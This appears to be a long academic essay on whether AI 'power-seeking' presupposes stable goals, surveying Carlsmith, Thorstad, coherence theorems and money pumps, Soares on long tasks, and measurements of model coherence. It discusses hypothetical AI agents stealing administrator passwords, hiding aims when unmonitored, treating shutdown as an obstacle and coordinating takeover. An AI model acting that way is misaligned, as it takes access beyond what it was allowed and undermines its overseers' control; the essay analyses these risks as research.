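The weak reading is hard to apply to new situations. Suppose the company is considering giving its assistant control of a client's payments for the first time. To apply clause (a), a forecaster has to work out what the assistant would be aiming at there. If the assistant had unity across contexts, its behaviour with the locked folders would be some evidence of this. If it is context-bound, the 200 episodes may be no evidence at all. So the weak reading removes stable goals from the definition, but the forecaster still needs evidence for clause (a), which would be easiest to get if the system had stable goals.

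Instrumental convergence is supposed to make it unnecessary to know which objective the system has, but the forecaster still needs to know something about it. Carlsmith observes in a footnote that systems with perfectly good objectives also have incentives to gain power, but that the objectives themselves can specify which ways of gaining it are acceptable. An assistant that wants to pay the client's bills *with the client's permission* could use more access but will not steal it. So the forecaster has to know at least that the objective in C lacks such a limit. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but argues that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something substantial about its final goals. A password and a longer deadline might both help the assistant, and which gives it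 more power may depend on what it is trying to do. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, and the assistant does not have such a chance.

Carlsmith's warning about conflating weaker and stronger concepts applies here too. An observer who sees the 200 episodes may correctly conclude that the assistant planned to gain access, call it a power-seeker, and then suppose that it was biding its time in the other 9,800 deployments. That last step assumes a system that has the aim in every deployment and hides it when hiding is useful. Such a system could produce the 2 per cent rate if those were the deployments in which it thought nobody was watching, but so could a context-bound system that reacts to an error message. The number of episodes alone is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other. The engineers could try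 to tell them apart by showing the assistant the same message with and without visible monitoring and seeing whether the rate changes.

Like Carlsmith, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the weak reading. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, they consider the objection that artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans, might not maximise anything. Its behaviour might instead come from many competing heuristics that different contexts activate. This idea comes partly from model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience which actions earn reward in which situations. They reply that a system can respond to instrumental incentives even if it is far from being a coherent maximiser.

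Part of their case is that a network trained with "model-free" methods may still have learned to plan internally, because "model-free" describes only how training adjusts the system. Planning is also more flexible than rules tied to particular contexts, so they expect a truly general system to be capable of it, and a planner should recognise how power would help it. This is a good reply to the claim that imperfect coherence rules out power-seeking. But recognising that power is valuable is only clause (c) of Carlsmith's conditional, and a forecast needs the other two clauses as well.

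Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further and suggest that even a system that could not plan might seek power dangerously. Training keeps heuristics that are useful, and some of these may gain power. This is possible but less well supported. Training selects heuristics for their usefulness in the situations that come up in training, and a system that cannot plan has no evident way of finding new ways to gain power when the situation changes. It also would not meet Carlsmith's definition, since it does not predict that an action will bring power and choose the action partly for that reason. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the whole argument from instrumental convergence as credible on present research, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

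### Which conditions have to last

Carlsmith's later *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) lists the conditions for the kind of power-seeking that worries him, an attempt to take over the world. It sorts them into agential prerequisites, goal-content prerequisites and incentives that favour takeover. His second essay of February 2025 restates them for "going rogue" more generally, as conditions on agency, motivation and incentives. The two lists are nearly the same, and most of the conditions concern a single occasion.

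| Group | Condition | What has to hold, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Can plan | A general ability, with no particular goal attached |
| Agency | Planning drives the behaviour | In the case at hand |
| Agency | Execution coherence | Until the system has carried out the plan |
| Agency | Considers a plan for gaining power | While it is choosing |
| Motivation | Cares about outcomes in the world | At least one part of its motivation, while it is choosing |
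| Motivation | Adequate time horizon | The outcome lies far enough ahead for the system to win power and use it |
| Incentives | The attempt is worth making | By the system's own standards, while it is choosing |

Execution coherence is the only condition that clearly requires something to last. The time horizon concerns what a goal is about, not how long the system has it. Someone drafting a will may care a good deal for one afternoon about what happens to a house in forty years, then not think about it again for a decade. Similarly, a system might have a goal about the year 2040 for the length of one conversation.

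In practice the two conditions tend to go together. If the power worth having takes months to acquire, something has to keep the plan going for that long. Stealing a password takes minutes, so the assistant meets both conditions easily in its 200 episodes. The dangerous agents in Carlsmith's 2025 series are generally systems that pursue real-world objectives for more than about a month, and he thinks the worst kinds of power-seeking require a fair amount of patience. Among his conditions on agency and motivation, he finds it hardest to judge whether existing agents have a long enough time horizon and whether they would consider going rogue. He thinks they meet the others "at least in weak forms".

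Researchers disagree about how long the horizons of future systems will be. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, from open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure, and they think developers will have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that optimises over unlimited time, though helping a company grow for five years would need a fairly long horizon. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes this as a weak point in the classic arguments, which often rely on the premise that an AI will care about the whole future. The usefulness of long tasks supports only a horizon about as long as the tasks.

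Carlsmith had already suggested in 2021 that designers might aim for short-term objectives. A system with such objectives has less to gain from deception or from hoarding resources, and it is more likely to give up power once it has finished using it. But he warned that a very capable system can still do a lot of harm in a short time. He also noted that people will want to automate long-term work, and that developers may find it hard to ensure that a system's objectives are short-term, especially if they train it on tasks with many steps.

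A long plan also needs a lasting source for its aim, but that source could be outside the model. Suppose one of the assistant's deployments begins a scheme that needs four more deployments to complete. If the aim turns up independently in 2 per cent of deployments, the chance that the next four all share it is 0.02^4, or about 1 in 6 million. But the deployments may not be independent. The first might leave instructions in a shared folder for the others to find, or all five might be working for the same client and run into the same error message. In either case the scheme could continue even if the model has no lasting goal, because the folder or the client's system would supply the aim each time. Execution coherence requires later behaviour to fit the plan, and this can happen without unity across contexts.

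Unity matters more when a scheme needs many copies of a model to work together. Carlsmith treats each running copy as a separate AI and says that copies might cooperate because they share long-term goals or because each expects to benefit from a deal. Shared goals are more likely among copies of one model, but he does not take them for granted, since each copy might want power for itself. Copies of a context-bound model may also want different things because their prompts differ. So evidence that a model lacks unity should lower the estimated probability of large coordinated schemes more than that of isolated attempts.

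### From useful to pursued

The incentive condition is a bigger problem for the weak reading than any of the conditions about time. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom conflates two claims in his statement of instrumental convergence, and that the argument for catastrophe needs a third claim.

*Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the further claim that these agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if the agents succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

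Thorstad illustrates the gaps with money. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him every month. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people try to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people would not much like to.

On the weak reading, the system had some objective on the occasion. Together with Goal Realization, this implies that power would probably have helped with that objective. It does not imply Goal Pursuit, because the system may have other objectives that matter more to it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* illustrates this with a person who wants to spend the next week with their family and also wants to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip repeatedly,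 but it would mean a month away from home, so they stay with their family and accept being slightly less sure about the paperclip. Even an agent that cared only about its paperclip might not attempt a takeover if doing so carried a 1 per cent chance of getting the paperclip destroyed.

The strong reading would not supply the missing step either. In his own example, Thorstad is a fairly coherent agent whose values stay the same from day to day, and those values keep him out of the bank. To infer that a system will pursue something because it would be useful, we also need to know what else the system cares about, how much, and how likely the attempt is to succeed. A lack of unity could even make matters worse, because a system's scruples, like its ambitions, may apply only in some contexts. The invented assistant leaves passwords alone in 9,800 deployments. If it had shown the same restraint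 in the other 200, those clients would have had no trouble.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument closes the gap by assuming enormous capability. If an AI could take over the world very easily and by many routes, it would run little risk of failure and could probably find a route its scruples allowed. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be enough for it to try. This is a coherent way to reach Goal Pursuit without assuming that the system has the same goals everywhere. But it covers only very powerful systems, and for weaker ones the incentives have to be weighed case by case.

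For the step to catastrophe, Thorstad argues that ordinary misalignment is not enough. A system that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity for the sake of tea. It would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or have some other goal that it could value strongly enough to outweigh it. He doubts that training will produce such systems, and part of his evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he says is far from the best. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours in order to speed up the research, a scenario he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It refused and gave moral reasons. (Thorstad also argues at length against formal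 theorems about power-seeking, which a later section takes up.)

The conversation shows that the model can represent the objection to the plan, which is weak evidence about what the model will pursue. Carlsmith said in 2021 that he expected systems to understand the objectives people intend, and that the difficulty lies in getting systems to pursue them. The evidence is weaker still if the model is context-bound, because its answers to a philosopher may not predict its behavior as an agent on a company's network. Anyone who takes the conversation as reassurance about other deployments has to assume some of the same unity that critics say the definition of power-seeking presupposes.

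Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may also be more than Carlsmith's argument needs. His fifth premise is that power-seeking will scale "in aggregate", which allows for many systems that each want only somewhat more resources or freedom, though he expects that at some point a takeover would involve systems that aim at it directly. Someone who relies on scattered attempts still has to explain how they add up. Carlsmith notes that if several AIs go rogue independently, they have to do so close enough together that people cannot catch and correct one before the next begins. For the company with the assistant, whether the 200 thefts a month become anything worse depends largely on how quickly its engineers find the error message.

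## The reply that capable systems will be coherent anyway

Some defenders of the power-seeking argument grant critics that "power-seeking" applies only to systems with stable, unified goals. They think this does not weaken the argument, because any AI system capable enough to threaten humanity will have such goals. On this view, a chatbot that argues for the landlord in the morning and the tenant in the afternoon lacks stable goals because it is not yet very capable.

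Defenders of this reply reject the third step of the charge, at least for the systems that matter, and have relied on two arguments. The first, from decision theory, is that an agent with inconsistent preferences will throw away things it values, and a very capable agent won't do that. The second is that people want AI systems that can finish long and difficult tasks, and finishing them may require something that looks like wanting.

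### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will always pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A.

1. It pays 1 dollar to swap A for B.
2. It pays 1 dollar to swap B for C.
3. It pays 1 dollar to swap C for A.

The agent now has what it started with but is 3 dollars poorer. Someone could repeat the trades until it ran out of money, so decision theorists call this a money pump. They also call the agent's strategy dominated, because refusing all three swaps would have been better in one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

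No utility function can fit circular preferences. An agent whose preferences do fit a utility function can't be led through a series of paid swaps back to the option it started with, because each swap it pays for gives it an option with higher utility.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, builds his case from examples. In one, borrowed from Omohundro, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky points out that this reasoning doesn't determine which city to prefer. There are six ways to rank three pizza toppings, and someone with any of those rankings will avoid paying for a series of swaps that ends with the topping they started with.

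### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A consistent ranking is not enough for preference coherence, because the numbers also have to give the right answers when multiplied by probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when this is possible. Their theorem covers preferences between lotteries, such as a 30 per cent chance of A and a 70 per cent chance of B, and takes the probabilities as given. It has four axioms:

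- **Completeness.** For any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X, or both.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If it strictly prefers X to Y, then it strictly prefers *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z to *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any Z and any probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1.
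- **Continuity.** If it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is strictly better than Y, and some other mixture of them is strictly worse.

An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. To see how utilities are assigned, suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and let *u*(A) = 1 and *u*(C) = 0. The agent then chooses between B for certain and a gamble between A and C. If it is indifferent when the chance of A is 70 per cent, then *u*(B) = 0.7. The axioms guarantee that some chance of A makes the agent indifferent, and that the same value of *u*(B) can be used in every other gamble.

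The agent in the money pump violates Transitivity. Yudkowsky holds that something similar happens in general, and he describes a family of theorems as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". His critics reconstruct the argument in three steps:

1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
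3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems can be represented as maximising expected utility.

Writers who use this argument usually add that such systems will appear goal-directed, acquire resources and resist being shut down.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that even if the conclusion is true, it predicts nothing. For any way a system might behave, we can define a utility function *U*(*h*, *a*), where *h* is everything that has happened to the system so far and *a* is an action. *U* is 1 if the system would take *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise. The system always gets the highest available score, so it is an expected-utility maximiser, even if it is a robot that only twitches.

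The victim of a money pump also counts as coherent if its preferences are about whole histories and not just about what it ends up owning. A tourist who pays for a sightseeing bus and gets off where she got on hasn't been exploited, because she wanted the ride. Similarly, a single utility function over whole histories can award a chatbot a point for arguing the landlord's case in some conversations and the tenant's in others. A system can therefore have coherent preferences in this sense without any unity across contexts.

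Defenders reply that they mean utility functions over outcomes. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* tries to show that coherence still rules out some behaviour when only final states matter. Suppose a policy steers towards X at one point when it could have reached Y, and towards Y at another when it could have reached X. If both choices are optimal, each outcome is at least as good as the other, so they must be equally good. The paper proves that if such conflicts link all the final states together, the policy is optimal only for an agent that values every final state equally, and so has nothing to aim for. Otherwise the policy is optimal for at least some values that distinguish between final states. Some behaviour fails this test, but the test is lenient because a policy can contradict itself about most outcomes and still pass.

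*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a more demanding test. It measures goal-directedness as the ratio between how likely a policy is to come from optimising a randomly chosen reward function and how likely it is to come from choosing a policy at random. A stricter version uses sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states, so an agent has to look ahead to reach them. Shah's tailored *U* would not help the twitching robot pass this version, because it gives a reward at every step. Xu and Rivera tried their method in small artificial environments with ten states and four actions. The policies it rated as more goal-directed tended to stay put less and reach more states. The method offers a way to test the claim that capable systems will be coherent, because a capable system could score low.

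The most convincing answer to Shah is that if developers grade an agent on its results, training will tend to remove strategies that go in circles, such as circular trades, because they score badly. Shah does not deny this, and he has said that people will probably build goal-directed agents. He argues that the reason to expect such agents comes from facts about training and demand, and that the theorem adds very little.

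Grace (2021) tries to keep more of the original argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. By goal-directed she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. An agent that cares about outcomes but pursues them inconsistently does worse by its own standards than it could, which gives it a reason to become more consistent. So Grace thinks agents are under pressure to become coherent, even if no theorem guarantees that they will. Shah answered that this works if one assumes that the agent cares about fairly simple things, but that this assumption already makes it goal-directed.

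Shah seems to be right about the logic. It is also unclear why the agent in the money pump should object to its losses, since it judged each swap to be worth more than a dollar at the time. The pressure to be coherent is easier to understand when it comes from trainers or owners, who can see the losses. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* repairs the argument differently, by counting a system as goal-directed if treating it as a utility maximiser predicts its behaviour better than treating it as a mechanism does. That makes goal-directedness partly a question about prediction, which a later section discusses.

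### Preferences with gaps

Shah's objection does not apply to the first step of the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023), writing as EJT, reviews the theorems cited for that step and argues that it is false, or at least unproven.

| Result | Content | Why it does not establish the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Four axioms are equivalent to maximising expected utility | It does not mention dominated strategies |
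| Savage | Similar, but derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It does not mention dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another theorem of the same type | It does not mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It does not cover preferences |
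| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for a suitable probability distribution | It assumes Completeness and Transitivity |

Most of the dispute is about Completeness. Thornley points out that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take either, but will prefer one if a dollar is added to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not create one. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps, so it requires more than that an agent choose one of the options when it has to.

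He also describes a money pump for gaps, which he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between that and the album, so it may swap them for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it may then swap the album for the egg. It ends up with the egg but not the dollar, which is worse than what it started with.

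Unlike the victim of the first pump, this agent never had to make the losing trades. Thornley suggests that it could follow a rule of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option it turned down earlier. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would keep the album rather than trade it for the egg alone. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg alone to the album. Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent from every money pump for Completeness and never makes it act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

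The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022. Thornley replies that the arguments for the other three assume Completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences. Gustafsson also has a stronger money pump for Completeness, which relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational does not depend on options the agent has already passed up. Even if that principle is sound, someone forecasting how AI systems will behave needs the claim that they will in fact ignore such options, and a system that follows Thornley's rule doesn't. *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to Thornley's post, states the underlying claim more precisely and offers a proof that it is false in general.

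Some of the replies to Thornley were about what counts as a coherence theorem. One commenter insisted that the theorems are obviously about coherence, whatever assumptions they make, and compared the post to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting. Thornley answered that he would accept a broader definition, but that the first step would still be false. The commenter also found Completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system that violates it. Thornley has since suggested an agent with no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. If this is a real gap in its preferences and not indifference, adding a small benefit to either option won't make the agent prefer it, so the agent has little reason to use resources to stay switched on. It is an open question whether anyone can build such an agent and keep it useful.

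Another reply is that real agents do not know which trades they will be offered. That is true, and an agent with gaps may sometimes lose out as a result. But an expected-utility maximiser can also lose money through ignorance, so such losses do not show that gaps are the problem. Memory may be a bigger difficulty, since an agent can follow Thornley's rule only if it remembers what it turned down. The hypothetical office assistant that starts each deployment afresh could not follow the rule from one deployment to the next.

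### Exploitation that never happens

Adam Bales, a co-author of the 2024 review of arguments for catastrophic risk, has questioned whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation and whether avoiding it would make a system an expected-utility maximiser. Thorstad cites him in support of the doubt that AI systems are well modelled as maximisers. Many writers assume that they are when they argue that power would be useful to agents and infer that agents will pursue it.

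Advanced AI might not avoid all exploitation. An agent with circular preferences loses money only if someone offers it the right trades in the right order. If the office assistant fell into the three-dollar loop in 1 of its 10,000 monthly deployments, the company would lose 3 dollars a month and probably never notice. Developers have much less reason to remove inconsistencies that cost them little or nothing.

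Defenders reply that their argument never required perfect coherence. One of Thornley's critics argued that an extremely powerful AI could be rational in every situation except for one tiny matter that never comes up. No utility function would represent its preferences exactly, but this would hardly matter to the case for concern. Thornley replied that he was attacking a weaker claim, that every agent that is not a maximiser has at least *some* situation in which it will choose a dominated strategy. The defenders' point about risk is still a good one, but it relies on an estimate of which inconsistencies training and competition will remove, instead of on the theorem. Those are presumably the inconsistencies that make the system worse at its work.

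A system can also be coherent in one kind of work without being coherent anywhere else. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* gives the example of a chess program that considers only legal moves. It will not hack its way out of a losing game or try to unsettle its opponent with insults, yet it is far better at chess than any human. Nobody can profit from inconsistencies in its play, and it has no preferences about anything outside the game. So even if the argument from exploitation succeeded, one could infer coherence only over the choices a system considers.

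### Wanting and long tasks

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares argues without relying on a theorem in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Some people had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and asked when those who had predicted "agents" would admit their mistake. Soares replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

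He defines wanting by behavior that an observer could see from outside. A system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles. A blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it. A chess program already wants checkmate to some extent, because it finds a way to win however its opponent plays.

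Soares argues that long real-world projects go wrong in ways nobody foresaw, so a system that reliably finishes them must keep returning to the same target after each setback instead of drifting towards something else. He considers this almost a tautology and treats it as a matter of degree. Developers are trying hard to build systems that can do long tasks, because such systems would be very valuable. Systems have become much better at these tasks since 2023, and the next section covers the measurements.

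Soares adds a second claim, for which he admits he gives even less argument: the target a system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting things that used to go along with having descendants, such as good meals and the admiration of friends. Birth control has since weakened that link. He expects an AI system to end up pursuing a similar mix of things that went along with success in training. A system that is very good at getting around obstacles would then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

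In a reply to the post, Paul Christiano agreed that more powerful systems will probably want things in this sense but objected that Soares had overstated the connection. Soares had given a long book series with a lot of foreshadowing as an example of a hard long-horizon task. Christiano suggested that an author could decide what will happen, write it down, and then add hints while writing the earlier chapters. Each of those steps is fairly ordinary, and if many long tasks can be split into steps like this, a system could do them by following a procedure, without much stubbornness at any point.

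Others in the discussion described a language model that people repeatedly ask for the best way to reach a goal given the latest setback. If the answers are good and a program carries them out, the combined system overcomes obstacles as well as Soares's argument requires, even if the model itself has no goal beyond answering. One comparison was to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting him towards a distant aim. The defenders answered that such a system still wants something, in that it wants whatever people prompt it to want, and that this kind of wanting would be very safe if developers could achieve it. This answer fits Soares's definition but makes his conclusion much less alarming.

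A later reviewer of the post listed other ways the wanting might be harmless. A system could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and the second desire might outweigh the first when they conflict, as it often does in people. Its drive to finish the task might not lead it to deceive its developers in situations unlike those in training. Or people could decide not to build autonomous systems for long tasks, though the reviewer acknowledged the economic pressure to build them.

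### Persistence or unity

Soares's argument most directly supports persistence within a task. Suppose an AI agent spends three weeks moving a hospital's patient records to a new computer system, despite corrupted files, a supplier who doesn't answer, and a ward that still uses paper. If it finishes, it kept to that aim for three weeks. The following month, the same model may work for the supplier in a dispute with the hospital and pursue the supplier's aims just as persistently. Its success at the first task doesn't show that the model has an aim that carries over to the second.

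Soares's argument might still lead to unity across contexts in two ways. The first is through his second claim. If training gives a model wants of its own, such as finishing tasks or getting high scores, those wants are part of the model and may be present in every deployment, whatever the prompt. A developer could look for them by giving the model two tasks with opposite aims and putting the same obstacle in the way of both. If the model breaks the same rule each time, that is some evidence of a shared want, although it could also be a shared habit. But Soares supports this claim mostly with the analogy to evolution. A human carries the same body and memories from one situation to the next, and a model deployed in thousands of separate conversations does not.

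The second way is through the length of the tasks. An agent that runs a company for five years has to negotiate, write software, hire people and answer complaints, and it has to pursue the company's interests in all of these roles. So for a long enough task, persistence already requires a good deal of unity. But the aim might come from a written plan that each copy of the model reads before it starts work. In that case, someone who studied the model alone might not find the unified goal that the whole arrangement has.

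Soares's argument also supports a claim weaker than unity that is still useful for forecasting. A model may carry its skill at removing obstacles from one job to another without carrying any particular aim. If so, whoever gives it a new aim should expect it to look for ways around obstacles, including missing permissions. This makes Carlsmith's inference from planning to power-seeking more plausible in each such case, provided that power would help with the new aim and none of the model's other aims holds it back.

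### What the reply would establish

Suppose all these arguments worked, and every highly capable AI system had one stable set of goals in all its deployments. The third step of the charge would then be false of those systems, and "power-seeking" could apply to them even on the strong reading. It would also be easier to predict a system's behavior in one deployment from its behavior in another.

None of this would show that the word "power-seeking" requires such goals. If every burglar in a city had planned burglaries for years, someone who broke into a house on impulse would still be a burglar. The arguments from exploitation and long tasks apply only to systems that are already very capable, so a defender who wants to say that a less capable, context-bound system sought power when it stole a password has to rely on the weak reading.

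## How coherent present AI systems are

The arguments from exploitation and long tasks concern systems that may exist one day, but researchers have also tested existing language models. One study found that models' failures become less coherent the longer the models work, while another found that preferences become more coherent as models get larger. Both can be right because they measured different things, though neither measured quite what the strong reading requires.

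### Whether models repeat their mistakes

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, proposed that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". He tested the idea with a survey in which five people ranked 60 organisms, well-known humans, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Within each kind, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

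The raters disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined three ideas: how well a single utility function explained the entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it avoided undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of Sohl-Dickstein's later work, suggests that the first two favour anything with simple, well-defined goals, which would explain why a thermostat can seem more coherent than Google.

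The later work replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their error into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Then

error = bias² + variance,

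and "error-incoherence" is variance divided by error. It is 0 if a model always goes wrong in the same way and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which automatic tests a model's code passed on each attempt. A model that passes a test in a fraction *p* of its attempts has an error of 1 − *p* on that test, a squared bias of (1 − *p*)², and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The table averages these quantities over ten tests for each of four invented models.

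| Invented model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same nine tests and fails the tenth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test in 90% of attempts | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Always fails every test | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes each test in 99.9% of attempts | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |

The models in the top two rows fail equally often. One has a blind spot, and the other slips unpredictably.

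The real models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. All were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The research was done in the summer of 2025, so these are no longer the strongest systems. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and multiple-choice questions on topics such as self-preservation.

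On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer on almost every attempt at one question about being disconnected. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more scattered. This doesn't prove that longer thinking causes the scatter. For some questions, a long argument may be able to make more answers plausible than a short one can.

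Model size had a less regular effect. On easy general-knowledge questions, the larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were slightly less consistent, but the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues took this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

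Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias. Averaging is practical for exam questions, but much less so for agents taking actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

### What the "Hot Mess" result can support

Critics mostly objected to what people might infer from the measure. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a rock is perfectly coherent by this definition, and so is a broken model that gives the same answer to everything. A model that almost never errs can count as extremely incoherent, but this does not mean it could not pursue a harmful goal. The third and fourth rows of the table show both cases. Another commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to randomise, so a perfect player could appear incoherent too.

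The post's author also considers the results on size mixed at best. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The experiment with small networks shows a clearer trend, but those networks went wrong because they lacked ability, so the trend is little evidence about a capable system with the wrong aim.

The rise in incoherence with length was not inevitable, though one commenter thought it trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes and therefore more variance. Incoherence here is variance divided by error. On a single pass/fail test, that ratio equals *p*, the probability of passing, so a model that starts failing more often becomes *less* incoherent by this measure.

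A more interesting defence of the paper is that a very capable system with a wrong goal would usually find the best way to pursue it, and so would fail in much the same way each time. Scattered failures would then be some evidence that a system is not of this kind. The post's author replied that a deceptive system might look friendly and incoherent during testing. A simpler difficulty is that, as Hägele and colleagues believe, none of the tasks involved a seriously misspecified training objective. They expect that where the objective is wrong, this fault would come to cause most of the error as models improve. The experiments are therefore little evidence about the case Carlsmith worries about, in which training has given a capable system faulty objectives.

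Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. In a reply to the post, they said that "cross-sample error-consistency" was a more precise name for what they had studied. They had not studied how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within one attempt are consistent with each other, and they agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The original abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, said that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act. The revised abstract says instead that their failures become more incoherent. In a later version of their blog post, the researchers describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and say that the effect of longer reasoning and action is their most robust finding. The revised paper still predicts that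 future systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, but this is a conjecture about goals based on measurements of how much errors vary across samples.

A system's error-incoherence is weak evidence of whether it seeks power. The invented office assistant looks for an administrator's password in 2 per cent of its deployments. If each theft counts as an error and every task carries a 2 per cent chance of theft, the assistant's error-incoherence is 0.98. If one error message always triggers a theft and nothing else does, it is 0. The clients suffer 200 thefts a month in both cases. An agent could also pursue a different wrong aim competently in each run. Its error-incoherence would be close to 1, yet it might seek power in any run where power would help.

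### Preferences that fit a utility function

The strongest evidence that language models are coherent concerns their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers.

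Because the answers varied, they fitted a model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*). The probability that the language model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, for example, the language model should choose *x* about 92 per cent of the time. A good fit means that one scale of values can account for a large number of separate choices.

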